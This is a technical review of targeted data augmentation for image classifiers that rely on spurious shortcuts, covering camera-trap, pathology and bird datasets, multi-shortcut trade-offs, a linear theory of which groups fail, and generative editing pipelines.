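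This fits the simulations by Gao and colleagues, in which randomising all domain-dependent features helped when there were few examples and domains. The training program also skipped the pasting step for between 10% and 50% of the examples, so the network could still learn about habitats from them.

### Effective robustness

*Accuracy on the Line* found that on iWildCam, networks' scores on images from new cameras rise roughly linearly with their scores on images from familiar ones. A network's effective robustness is how far its score in new domains exceeds what this line predicts from its in-domain score.

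Gao and colleagues found that generic augmentations moved networks along the line that predicts out-of-domain scores from in-domain scores, while selective copy-paste put them above it. Methods that encourage domain invariance also put networks above the line, but most of these networks scored lower at new cameras than one trained without augmentation. A network can therefore have high effective robustness because its in-domain score is low.

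Without augmentation, the scores were 46.5 at familiar cameras and 30.2 at new ones, and with RandAugment they were 48.9 and 33.3. A line through these two points gives a rough prediction of 35.0 at new cameras for a network that scores 50.2 at familiar ones, as the copy-paste network did. That network scored 36.5, so only about 1.5 points of its gain would count as effective robustness. Indiscriminate pasting scored 47.1 and 34.7, which is 3.7 points above the line. By this estimate, it has more effective robustness than selective pasting but scores lower at new cameras. The line is based on two noisy averages, so the exact numbers mean little.

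Camelyon17 has no such line. *Accuracy on the Line* found that networks with 95% in-domain accuracy had accuracies from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. Strong augmentation reduced this spread but did not remove it. To deal with the variation, Gao and colleagues trained 20 networks with each method. RandAugment and stain jitter had similar in-domain accuracies (94.9% and 96.7%), but their accuracies at the new hospital differed by 15 points.

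### Smaller gains with CLIP

Targeted augmentation gave smaller gains when Gao and colleagues started from a large CLIP model. Copy-paste raised macro F1 on iWildCam from 43.5 to 45.5, and stain jitter raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 96.0% to 97.1%. CLIP without targeted augmentation already did better than the smaller networks with it.

The two kinds of improvement still add up, at least partly. On Camelyon17, the extra 1.1 points removed more than a quarter of the remaining errors.

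### Does colour jitter help or harm on tumour slides?

Wiles and colleagues reported that colour jitter lowers performance on Camelyon17, which seems to contradict the large gain from stain jitter. One possible explanation is that colour jitter destroys useful information, while stain jitter changes colours only in ways that real differences in staining could.

A direct comparison gives little support to this explanation. Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, trained networks on slides from one hospital and tested them on nine datasets with different staining, including four from the other Camelyon17 hospitals. They measured AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table averages their results for networks trained without colour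 normalisation, which adjusts all slides to a common colour. The versions with hue or stain changes also include the brightness and contrast changes.

| Training | Four Camelyon17 hospitals (AUC) | All nine test sets (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations and flips | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Hue and saturation, light | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Hue and saturation, strong | 0.96 | 0.95 |
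| Stain jitter, light | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Stain jitter, strong | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Ordinary changes to hue and saturation worked about as well as stain jitter when their range was wide enough. Changes to brightness and contrast were less effective. With them, the AUC at one hospital was only 0.18, meaning the network ranked healthy tissue above tumour tissue most of the time, which suggests that colour was misleading it. Tellez and colleagues argue that the augmented colours should cover those of the unseen laboratories, the same requirement as for hue in Colored MNIST. Strong colour changes lowered performance by less than 1% on average at the hospital that supplied the training slides.

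Colour normalisation wasn't necessary either, since the study's best-ranked method was light stain jitter without it. Greyscale images combined with brightness and contrast changes also gave fairly good results, with an average AUC of 0.94, so most of the useful information seems to be in the tissue's structure.

The conflict with Wiles and colleagues' result probably comes from what they tested and how they measured it. Their result is for a single RandAugment operation called "color", which in the usual implementation changes saturation but not hue. A pinkish slide becomes paler or more vivid but stays pinkish, so the network may still recognise the hospital. They also plotted each operation's deviation from a mean, apparently the average over all the operations tested. If so, a negative value shows that the operation did worse than average, but not necessarily worse than no augmentation.

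Chance may have contributed too. Wiles and colleagues used five random seeds, which is few for a dataset where networks with the same in-domain accuracy can differ by 45 points at a new hospital. In the same study, hand-designed augmentation was among the best approaches for unseen Camelyon17 hospitals, and the standard ImageNet augmentation was random crops and colour jitter. So the evidence doesn't support a general warning against colour jitter on tumour slides. A firmer answer would require comparing saturation, hue and stain changes on the same network and hospitals.

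### Mixing images of the same class

Stain jitter requires knowledge of the dyes, and copy-paste requires outlines of the animals. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, proposed a more general method, LISA, which needs only class and domain labels. It uses these labels to choose which images to blend with Mixup or CutMix. One version pairs images of the same class from different domains, and another pairs images of different classes from the same domain.

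Waterbirds shows why the first version can remove a shortcut. Let the background $b$ be 1 for water and 0 for land. Blending a waterbird on water with a waterbird on land gives the background a value of

$$\tilde b = \lambda \cdot 1 + (1-\lambda)\cdot 0 = \lambda.$$

Blending a landbird on water with a landbird on land gives the same value. If $\lambda$ has the same distribution for both classes, the blended background does not predict the kind of bird. Both images have the same label, so the label does not need to be blended. Ordinary Mixup keeps background and label correlated.

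Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ERM, 56.2% with ordinary Mixup and 89.2% with LISA, which used both versions. However, giving small groups more weight during training reached 88.0% without any mixing. LISA also makes the groups more balanced because it repeatedly picks partners from the rarer background, so the blending itself may account for little of the gain.

On Camelyon17, Yao and colleagues blended any two images of the same class, regardless of hospital, because this worked best. Accuracy rose from 70.3% to 77.1%, but the standard deviation was over 6 points. Blending images of the same class from the same hospital reached 75.5%, even though this can't break a link between hospital and label, so most of the gain may come from ordinary regularisation.

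Gao and colleagues found that LISA helped less than their targeted augmentations. It scored 73.6% on Camelyon17 and 29.4 on BirdCalls, both above training without augmentation, but only 29.6 on iWildCam, slightly below it. On iWildCam, the blending is a more likely problem than the choice of habitat, since it can leave two faint animals on two overlapping backgrounds. The partner photograph shows the same species, so its habitat should be as suitable as one chosen by copy-paste.

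### Combining targeted augmentation with pretraining

*Connect Later* (Qu and Xie, 2024) keeps the hand-designed augmentations but adds an earlier stage of training. The network first learns from unlabelled images with generic augmentations such as crops, then trains on labelled images with the targeted augmentation. The table shows how much each stage contributes to performance in new domains.

| Training | iWildCam (macro F1) | Camelyon17 (accuracy, %) |
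|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30.4 | 65.2 |
| Pretraining only | 31.2 | 91.4 |
| Targeted augmentation only | 36.1 | 90.5 |
| Both | 36.9 | 94.9 |

On Camelyon17, pretraining alone did about as well as stain jitter, even though pretraining uses no information about dyes. On iWildCam, pretraining added less than a point, and almost all of the improvement came from copy-paste.

Qu and Xie attribute the difference to how generic augmentations connect images. They trained classifiers to tell which of two groups an augmented image came from, such as elephants at one camera or zebras at another, and treated frequent confusion as a strong connection. Pretraining should transfer well if groups that share either a class or a domain are more strongly connected than groups that share neither. Camelyon17 met this condition, but iWildCam did not. On iWildCam, groups that shared only a camera had a connection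 of 0.071, slightly below the 0.076 for groups that shared neither species nor camera.

That is a narrow margin. The Camelyon17 network was also pretrained on unlabelled tissue slides, while the iWildCam network was pretrained on ImageNet photographs. More relevant pretraining images might have helped on iWildCam too.

They also give a general recipe for designing a targeted augmentation. A researcher chooses a feature that differs between the training and target domains, estimates its distribution in the target domain, and builds a transformation that gives training examples new values from that distribution. For example, one of their astronomy tasks has labels mainly for bright, nearby objects, so the augmentation simulates how each object would look from further away. The researcher still has to identify the feature and know how to change it.

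### Letting the network choose what to change

D-GAP, the method of Wang and colleagues that mixes amplitudes on camera-trap photographs, tries to automate this choice. It changes an image most at the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive:

1. The program takes a labelled training image $x_1$ and an unlabelled image $x_2$ from the target domain, and calculates the amplitudes $A_1$ and $A_2$ of their Fourier transforms.
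2. For each frequency $(u,v)$ in a chosen region, it measures how strongly a small change in amplitude would affect the training loss:

$$G(u,v) = \left|\frac{\partial L(x_1, y)}{\partial A_1(u,v)}\right|.$$

3. It standardises these values and converts them into mixing weights $D(u,v)$ between a fixed minimum and maximum.
4. It mixes the amplitudes and rebuilds the image with the phase of $x_1$:

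$$A_{\text{mix}} = (1-D)A_1 + D A_2.$$

5. It blends the result with an ordinary pixel-by-pixel mixture of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which restores some detail lost in the frequency step.

The next table compares D-GAP with simpler versions in new domains. Galaxy10 contains galaxy images from different telescopes. Every row starts from a pretrained network. The fixed version mixes mainly low frequencies instead of using the network's sensitivity.

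| Training | iWildCam (macro F1) | Camelyon17 (%) | BirdCalls (macro F1) | Galaxy10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No D-GAP augmentation | 31.2 | 91.4 | 30.1 | 54.3 |
| Pixel mixing only | 29.1 | 69.8 | 32.4 | 68.2 |
| Frequency mixing only | 35.6 | 95.7 | 37.6 | 77.9 |
| Fixed low-frequency mixing | 36.0 | 96.1 | 38.4 | 80.5 |
| Full D-GAP | 36.8 | 96.4 | 40.7 | 83.4 |

The full method beat the best generic alternatives by 2.1 points on iWildCam, 4.2 on Camelyon17, 5.6 on BirdCalls and 9.3 on Galaxy10. Most of its gain over the first row came from mixing frequencies. Compared with fixed mixing, using the network's sensitivity added only 0.8 points on iWildCam and 0.3 on Camelyon17, and 2.3 on BirdCalls and 2.9 on Galaxy10. Each training step took nearly four times as long as with ERM.

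D-GAP uses unlabelled target images, so it solves an easier problem than domain generalization and can copy the new hospital's colours directly. Its 96.4% on Camelyon17 therefore can't be compared fairly with the 90.5% for stain jitter, which used no slides from that hospital and trained a network from scratch. Connect Later is a closer comparison because it also assumes access to unlabelled target data. D-GAP did better on Camelyon17, but on iWildCam its 36.8 is about the same as the 36.9 that Qu and Xie reported with copy-paste.

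A classifier's high sensitivity to a frequency doesn't show that the frequency contains a shortcut, since a good classifier should also be sensitive to core features. Wang and colleagues compared which frequencies were most sensitive in different images. On Galaxy10, the most sensitive tenth of frequencies overlapped by 0.555 for images from the same domain but different classes, and by 0.545 for images of the same class from different domains. The pattern was similar on Office-Home. Sensitivity seems slightly more related to domain than to class, but the difference is too small to identify a shortcut reliably.

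## What happens when the data contain several shortcuts?

Selective copy-paste puts an animal on a new background, but the animal keeps the colours and lighting of the camera that photographed it. An augmentation that removes one shortcut can therefore leave others in place. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that such an augmentation can also make a network do worse on images where the remaining shortcuts mislead.

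### UrbanCars: a background and a companion object

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset with exactly two shortcuts. Each image shows a car in the centre against a background, with a smaller object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as vans and pickup trucks. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and urban objects include stop signs. Country backgrounds include forest roads, and country objects include cows.

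In training, the background and the object each match the car's label 95% of the time, independently of each other. *GRIT* (2025), which later used the dataset to test another method, reports that both match in 3,610 of the 4,000 training images per class, only the object matches in 190, only the background matches in 190, and neither matches in 10. The test set contains every combination equally often.

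The table shows how accuracy changes, in percentage points, when one or both shortcuts mislead. The baseline is in-distribution accuracy, which weights the groups by how common they are in training. All the networks are ResNet-50s.

| Training | In-distribution accuracy (%) | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Cutout | 97.8 | −15.8 | −10.4 | −71.4 |
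| Mixup | 98.3 | −12.6 | −9.3 | −61.8 |
| AugMix | 98.2 | −10.3 | −12.1 | −70.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| CF+F | 96.8 | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

CutMix is the clearest case of the Whac-A-Mole effect. It more than halved the loss from a misleading object but tripled the loss from a misleading background. Li and colleagues also count Cutout, AugMix and CF+F as examples, but with these the loss from the neglected shortcut grew by less than one point. They report only averages over six runs, so differences that small could be noise.

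CF+F, which was designed to counter shortcuts, makes one kind of altered image by greying out the car and another by replacing everything outside a box around the car with random noise. The noise removes the companion object completely but leaves some background inside the box, which may be why CF+F fixed only the object shortcut.

The effect also occurs with methods other than augmentation. When the training method GroupDRO had labels for the background only, it reduced the loss from misleading backgrounds from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but the loss from misleading objects rose from 11.3 to 26.9 points.

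### ImageNet-W: a watermark on cardboard boxes

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many training photographs of the class "carton" have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has such a watermark. To test whether networks rely on it, they added a semi-transparent Chinese watermark to every validation photograph and called the result ImageNet-W.

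The watermark lowered the overall accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Even CLIP models that had never trained on ImageNet became 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons. Carton pictures in LAION, on which some of these models trained, often have watermarks too.

The gain in accuracy on cartons is better evidence of a shortcut than the drop in overall accuracy. Across all the photographs, the average probability that the ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, so much of the 26.7-point drop probably came from other mistakes, such as those caused by the characters obscuring the object. The wording also mattered. In its supplement, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* reports results for six other texts in several languages and scripts, which lowered overall accuracy by 3 to 12 points and raised accuracy on cartons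 by 4 to 34.

The next table compares augmentations each aimed at one of three ImageNet shortcuts. The researchers retrained only the network's last layer for this comparison. The texture column gives the change in accuracy on stylised photographs. The background column gives the change in accuracy when an object's background comes from a random class instead of its own.

| Training | Gain on cartons from the watermark | Texture | Background |
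|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| Random watermarks | +14 | −69.3 | −5.3 |
| Style transfer | +36 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
| New backgrounds | +36 | −68.4 | −4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | +10 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

Each augmentation reduced reliance on the shortcut it targeted, but style transfer and background replacement also seemed to increase reliance on the watermark. Li and colleagues point out that style transfer preserves the outlines of the watermark's characters and sometimes makes them stand out more, while background replacement leaves any characters that lie over the carton.

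But the validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so an increase from 30 to 36 points amounts to three photographs. When a whole network was trained on Stylized-ImageNet, the gain on cartons was 52 points instead of 40, a difference of six photographs, yet the watermark reduced overall accuracy by 17 points, compared with 27 after ordinary training. These results clearly show that the two augmentations leave the watermark shortcut in place, but the evidence that they strengthen it is weak.

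### Li and colleagues' remedy

Li and colleagues argue that one classifier may struggle with several augmentations at once, because an augmentation aimed at one shortcut can make the classifier rely more on another. Their method, Last Layer Ensemble, uses one shared network to extract features, followed by several final layers. One final layer learns from the original images, and each of the others learns from images altered by a single type of augmentation. Another classifier estimates which type of augmentation a test image most resembles, and the method uses that estimate to weight the final layers' predictions.

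On UrbanCars, one augmentation pasted the car and its companion object onto a background from the other class, and a second replaced the companion object with one from the other class. When the background and companion object were both misleading, using these augmentations reduced the loss of accuracy from 69.2 points to 5.9.

An experiment on ImageNet separated the contribution of the augmentations from that of the extra layers. The watermark's effect on cartons was 30 points with ERM, 18 with a single final layer trained on all the altered images, and 10 with the full method. So the augmentations alone explain more than half of the improvement on watermarks. They explain much less of the improvement on backgrounds, where the losses were 5.2, 5.1 and 3.8 points respectively.

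Separate layers may be unnecessary if each altered image randomises all the shortcuts together. Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars and trained a single ResNet-50 on images with random backgrounds and objects. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 points when only the background was misleading, fell by 2.1 points when only the object was, and rose by 0.5 points when both were. In Li and colleagues' altered images, by contrast, one of the two shortcuts still matched the label. Training differed between the two studies, so this comparison is only suggestive.

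### A rule for which groups fail

Li and colleagues called for a theory of the effect, and Alavi derived one for a linear model. Each image has a core feature that agrees with the label with probability $p$, and several shortcuts, each with its own probability of agreeing. The features are independent given the label.

With unlimited data, logistic regression gives each feature a vote whose size Alavi calls its salience:

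$$s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An edit changes one suspected shortcut and is meant to leave the label correct. A shortcut is covered if the available edits randomise it. A covered shortcut agrees with the label half the time, so its salience is $\log 1 = 0$ and it does not affect the prediction.

Now consider a group of images in which the core feature is correct and each shortcut either agrees with the label or misleads. The model classifies the group correctly if its margin is positive:

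$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{uncovered, agreeing}} s_j - \sum_{\text{uncovered, misleading}} s_j.$$

Suppose the core feature agrees with the label 80% of the time, shortcut A 95% and shortcut B 90%. Their saliences are 1.39, 2.94 and 2.20, which gives the following margins.

| Group | Nothing randomised | A randomised | B randomised | Both randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts agree | +6.53 | +3.58 | +4.33 | +1.39 |
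| Only A misleads | +0.64 | +3.58 | −1.56 | +1.39 |
| Only B misleads | +2.13 | −0.81 | +4.33 | +1.39 |
| Both mislead | −3.76 | −0.81 | −1.56 | +1.39 |

Without augmentation, the model correctly classifies the group where only shortcut B points to the wrong label, because A and the core feature together outweigh B. Randomising A removes its contribution, so the group's margin falls from +2.13 to −0.81 and the model misclassifies it. In general, randomising a shortcut makes the model fail on a group exactly when the shortcut agreed with the label in that group and the group's margin was positive but no larger than the shortcut's salience.

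Li and colleagues describe the effect as an increase in reliance on one shortcut caused by removing another. In this model, however, B's vote is 2.20 both before and after A is randomised. Accuracy falls on images where B indicates the wrong class because A no longer offsets B's vote. Such a drop therefore doesn't show that the network relies more on B than it did before.

The worst group is always one in which every uncovered shortcut misleads, and its margin is the core's salience minus the summed salience of those shortcuts. Covering another shortcut can only raise this margin. In the example, randomising A raises the margin from −3.76 to −0.81, although the number of failing groups rises from one to two. Worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show either change, since it is zero in both cases.

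Augmentation doesn't always have to cover every shortcut. The model classifies every group correctly once the core feature's salience exceeds the sum of the uncovered shortcuts' saliences, so the smallest sufficient set consists of the shortcuts with the highest saliences. If the core feature in the example agreed with the label 95% of the time, its salience would be 2.94, and covering A alone would be enough. According to Alavi, *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal* (2022) showed earlier that removing a subset of the shortcuts can be enough. Its method first identifies the relevant shortcuts and then builds a model robust to them.

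Removing shortcuts also lowers accuracy in the training domain. In the example, the model trained without augmentation classifies 96.7% of images there correctly. When both shortcuts are randomised, the model can use only the core feature and classifies 80% correctly.

The same rule holds when the core feature and the shortcuts that augmentation does not cover always match the label in training, and gradient descent runs for a very long time. The model then approaches the solution that separates the classes by the widest margin. In this case, a feature's salience is the square of its magnitude, so a large shortcut can outweigh a small core feature.

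### Testing the rule on cats and dogs

Alavi tested the rule on CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts: a black or white patch in one corner, a red or blue tint, a green or magenta border, and faint horizontal or vertical stripes. Each shortcut agreed with the label in 95% of the training images. A program drew the shortcuts, so it could randomise any of them exactly. Alavi trained ResNet-18 networks with all 16 sets of shortcuts covered by augmentation and tested each network on all 16 combinations of agreeing and misleading shortcuts.

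ERM reached 99.2% accuracy in distribution and 0.0% in the worst group. Covering all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% that a network can reach from the animals alone. Averaged over the possible sets of covered shortcuts, worst-group accuracy was only 0.1% with one covered, 0.7% with two and 6.3% with three. The theory predicts this failure because every shortcut was easier for the network to use than the animal's shape.

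Covering only some of the shortcuts also lowered accuracy where predicted. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average when the newly covered shortcut had agreed with the label and a shortcut that was still uncovered pointed to the wrong label. Across all the comparisons, 72.5% of the changes were statistically significant, and 97.6% of those were in the predicted direction.

In groups whose misleading shortcuts were all covered already, covering another shortcut lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on average, and by 24.5 points when that shortcut was the last one left uncovered. The prediction was that accuracy would not change, because the core feature alone should be enough. That prediction assumes that the core feature is always correct in these groups, but some cats and dogs are hard to tell apart in such small photographs, and the remaining shortcuts had helped the network to classify them.

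The shortcuts' effects added up almost exactly according to the rule. Alavi used the effect of each shortcut alone to predict accuracy for groups with several misleading shortcuts, and the predictions explained 99.6% of the variation. But these shortcuts were planted independently of one another, and natural ones may interact in other ways. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers, suggests that a weak shortcut might make a model rely less on a strong one, but leaves the question open.

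The edits also had to cover every training image. When Alavi edited only half of them, worst-group accuracy was 40.3%, compared with 70.9% when all were edited. The shortcuts still predicted the label in the unedited half, so the network kept using them to some extent.

### The same test on bird photographs

The second test used bird photographs with two shortcuts. Alavi pasted birds on to land or water backgrounds, as in Waterbirds, and 95% of the backgrounds matched the bird. A semi-transparent stock-photo watermark matched the label in 90% of images. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

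| Randomised in training | Neither misleads | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.6 | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | 99.3 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Watermark | 99.2 | 86.2 | 99.5 | 85.8 |
| Both | 98.3 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 |

Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with nothing covered, 93.4% with the background covered, 85.8% with the watermark covered and 98.2% with both covered. These figures can be slightly below the lowest number in their row because Alavi found the worst group separately in each of five runs. The Whac-A-Mole losses were much smaller here than on the cats and dogs. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark was misleading, and randomising the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% when only the background was.

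Full coverage also reduced in-distribution accuracy much less here, from 98.9% to 98.5%, probably because the pretrained network could already recognise birds well. The same pattern appeared with a CLIP model, where randomising the background lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 94.8% when only the watermark was misleading.

These results confirm the direction of the changes but not their size. By Alavi's average measured saliences, the core feature outweighed both shortcuts together, so the rule predicted that no group would fail. The losses came from a minority of birds that were harder than average for the network to classify.

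It is also unclear whether the network relied more on the second shortcut, the watermark, after Alavi randomised the background. Changing the watermark then shifted the network's output by 3.3 units, up from 2.6. However, the scale of the outputs varies between training runs, so the larger shift doesn't necessarily mean that the watermark accounted for a larger share of the decision.

### Coverage does not transfer to other shortcuts

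Alavi tested whether a network trained to ignore several shortcuts learns to concentrate on the object and so ignores other shortcuts too. Alavi added four more planted shortcuts to the cats and dogs, including a second corner patch and a small checkerboard, and randomised only the original four.

The network used the new shortcuts. When at least one new shortcut pointed to the wrong label and all the original ones pointed to the right one, augmentation lowered average accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3%. Accuracy dropped significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of this kind and rose in none. In the other four groups, only one new shortcut pointed to the wrong label, and the other three outweighed it. Randomising all eight shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy from zero to 68.6%.

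The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* similarly warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to rely on others. It adds that testing on known shortcuts shows whether the model avoids them, but not whether it uses meaningful features instead.

Having many shortcuts also makes each one harder to detect. With all eight present, randomising any one of them changed at most 1.3% of an ordinary network's predictions, because the other seven still indicated the same answer. Someone who altered only the border might conclude that the network ignored it. Measuring the change in the network's raw output is a more sensitive test because it can reveal an influence too small to change the prediction.

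### What if an edit changes the object itself?

The edits in these experiments were exact, but a program that replaces a background may also damage or replace the animal. A false accept is an edit that passes the automatic check even though it changed the content that determines the label. Training on false accepts teaches the network that the core feature does not predict the label.

Suppose the core feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and the only uncovered shortcut agrees 90% of the time. If a share $\delta$ of the training images are false accepts, the core feature now agrees with probability

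$$0.95(1-\delta) + 0.05\delta = 0.95 - 0.9\delta.$$

The core feature outvotes the shortcut only while this is above 0.9, so the model tolerates a false-accept rate of up to 5.6%. If the shortcut is covered too, the core feature only has to do better than chance, and the limit is 50%. Alavi's general formula is

$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1},$$

where $R$ is the sum of the uncovered saliences and $\sigma(R) = 1/(1+e^{-R})$. Greater coverage lowers $R$ and therefore raises the tolerated rate. In a simulation with five shortcuts, the formula gave limits of 7.7%, 24.3% and 39.0% with two, three and four of them covered, and the observed limits were within about one percentage point.

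A model fitted perfectly to noiseless data is much more fragile. Suppose every waterbird in the training set has a watermark, no landbird does, and the edits randomise only the background. One faulty edit replaces a waterbird with a landbird but keeps the watermark and the label "waterbird". The watermark now predicts the label in every image, but the bird does not. Under a mild condition on the edits, the widest-margin solution then uses only the watermark.

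In a simulation of this case with 1,000 training examples, one false accept reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Penalizing large weights helped, and with the strongest penalty tested, the model tolerated 30 false accepts. The result also depends on the watermark never appearing with the wrong label in training. If the training data included even one genuine photograph of a landbird with a watermark, the model would again give some weight to the bird.

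Alavi tested the effect of false accepts on the bird photographs by pasting a bird of the other class into some of the edits and keeping the original label. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| False accepts | Only background randomised | Background and watermark randomised |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.4 | 98.2 |
| 5% | 63.4 | 96.8 |
| 10% | 45.7 | 85.9 |
| 20% | 16.5 | 78.9 |

Partial coverage was far more fragile, as the theory predicts. With only the background covered, 5% false accepts cut worst-group accuracy by 30 points. In the last row, the fully covered network called every bird a landbird and was right 78.9% of the time because most of the birds are landbirds.

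The exact limits Alavi predicted before the experiment, 10% and 50%, were too high. They assumed that the two classes were equally common, but only 21% of the birds were waterbirds. A corrected formula gives limits of about 3% and 21%, which fit the results better, but Alavi derived it after seeing them. False accepts also did harm on the cats and dogs, but without a sharp limit. With full coverage, worst-group accuracy fell gradually from 73.3% to 54.7% as the false-accept rate rose to 30%.

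Performance also depends on how the network learns from the edits. These bird networks had an extra penalty for giving different predictions for an original image and its edited version, similar to the one that worked well on coloured digits with black-and-white copies. At 10% false accepts, the fully covered network had a worst-group accuracy of 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it. When an edit has replaced the bird, the penalty pushes the network to give the same answer for two different birds.

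## Can generative models find and edit out shortcuts automatically?

The targeted augmentations described so far needed a person to identify the shortcut, and often also outlines of the objects or a program that could redraw the shortcut exactly. Generative models, which create or alter images, could make both the search and the editing automatic. The full pipeline has four steps:

1. Propose a suspected shortcut, such as the background.
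2. Edit training images with a generative model to change that feature.
3. Check that each edit made the intended change and left the label correct.
4. Retrain the classifier on the edited images.

Early methods automated only the editing, and later ones have tried to automate the other steps too.

### Learning the edit from group labels

In *Model Patching*, Goel, Gu and colleagues (2020) started from images with group labels, so they already knew the shortcut. They trained CycleGAN, the image generator that later did well in the study by Wiles and colleagues, to convert images between groups of the same class. For example, it could turn a photograph of a waterbird on water into one of a waterbird on land. CycleGAN doesn't need matching pairs of photographs for training.

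The classifier then trained on original and converted images, with a penalty on predictions that differed between the converted versions. If an image has $k$ versions $\tilde x_1, \dots, \tilde x_k$, one for each group in its class, and $\bar f$ is the average of the classifier's predictions for them, the main part of the penalty is

$$L = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{z=1}^{k} \text{KL}\left(f(\tilde x_z)\,\Vert\,\bar f\right),$$

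where KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 on water and 0.1 on land, the penalty is 0.37. If it gives the same probability on both, the penalty is zero.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.7% with ERM to 89.1%. The learned edits explain only part of this gain, because the training also gave extra weight to the worst group in each class. When Goel and colleagues replaced CycleGAN with rotations, flips, cutout and similar operations, worst-group accuracy still reached 88.5%. The largest accuracy gap between groups within a class was smaller with CycleGAN, at 3.1 points compared with 6.5 for those operations. Using both kinds of augmentation gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%.

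They also tried the method on photographs of skin lesions, where about half of the benign lesions but none of the malignant ones appeared with a coloured bandage. They used CycleGAN to add and remove bandages only in benign photographs, so every bandage in the training data still appeared with a benign lesion. The edits alone couldn't break the correlation, and the method depended on the penalty. Worst-group accuracy rose from 65.6% to 77.5%, but AUC stayed at 92.5%. The classifier may simply have called more lesions malignant. It may also have improved without raising AUC, because a classifier that stops using bandages loses a cue that still works on ordinary test images.

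### Describing the edits in words

ALIA (Automated Language-guided Image Augmentation) doesn't need group labels. In *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023) used a captioning model to describe the training images and a language model to condense the captions into fewer than ten descriptions of settings, such as a bird "on rocks". A diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing random noise, then edited the training images to match these settings.

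One of the two filters used CLIP to remove obvious failures. The other removed edited images that a classifier trained on the originals labeled with high confidence. A correct high-confidence label suggested that the edit had changed too little, and a wrong one that it had damaged the object.

The second filter could fail when the classifier relies on a shortcut. If an edit moves a waterbird onto land, a classifier that uses backgrounds may confidently predict "landbird". The filter would then discard a correct edit that could have helped reduce the classifier's reliance on backgrounds.

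The evidence for ALIA also weakened after publication. The project page by Dunlap and colleagues reports that ALIA outperformed ordinary augmentation and images generated from text alone by up to 15%. They later found a bug in how their program saved models. According to their code repository, ordinary augmentation then outperformed ALIA on CUB, a dataset of bird species. The revised paper still reports gains over ordinary augmentation on fine-grained tasks, including domain generalization.

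ALIA proposes settings that occur in the data, without checking whether the classifier performs poorly on them. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) criticises this lack of feedback. Its method revises the prompts using the classifier's errors and the generated images, and it outperformed ALIA with fewer generated images.

### Finding shortcuts from a classifier's mistakes

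Alavi proposed another way to use the classifier's errors. If a classifier relies on backgrounds, its mistakes should mostly have unusual backgrounds, while its most confident correct answers should have typical ones. The method works as follows:

1. For each class, collect up to 200 held-out images that the classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong, and 500 training images that it classifies correctly with the most confidence.
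2. Caption both sets with a vision-language model, and use CLIP to measure which concepts are more common in one set than in the other.
3. Have a language model turn the differences into hypotheses, and drop any that concern the object itself instead of its context.
4. Edit images to add or remove each suspected feature, and have a vision-language model check the edits.
5. Keep a hypothesis if its edits change the classifier's score for the correct class more than control edits do.
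6. Check a sample of the edits with two other models, and retrain on edits of the remaining kinds.

On Waterbirds, 93% of the difficult landbird images had water backgrounds, averaged over three runs, compared with none of the confident ones. The hypotheses for landbirds included "waterfront scenes" and "a forested environment". For the other datasets, the hypotheses included both shortcuts in UrbanCars and gender in CelebA.

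The control edits matter because the confident images have unusually high scores, so almost any large change will lower them. Alavi first used small brightness changes and a slight blur as controls, but the test then wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one water background with another. Alavi therefore added placebo edits as controls after seeing the main results. In one Waterbirds run, changing the type of background lowered the score by 8.7 units on average, compared with 1.9 for the placebo.

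In these comparisons, which used exact edits, the test rejected none of the 89 first-round hypotheses it could examine, even with the placebo controls. Most of the selection had therefore happened in the earlier steps. The test was more useful after retraining, when the placebo controls kept it from reporting shortcuts that the classifier no longer used.

### Results with generated edits

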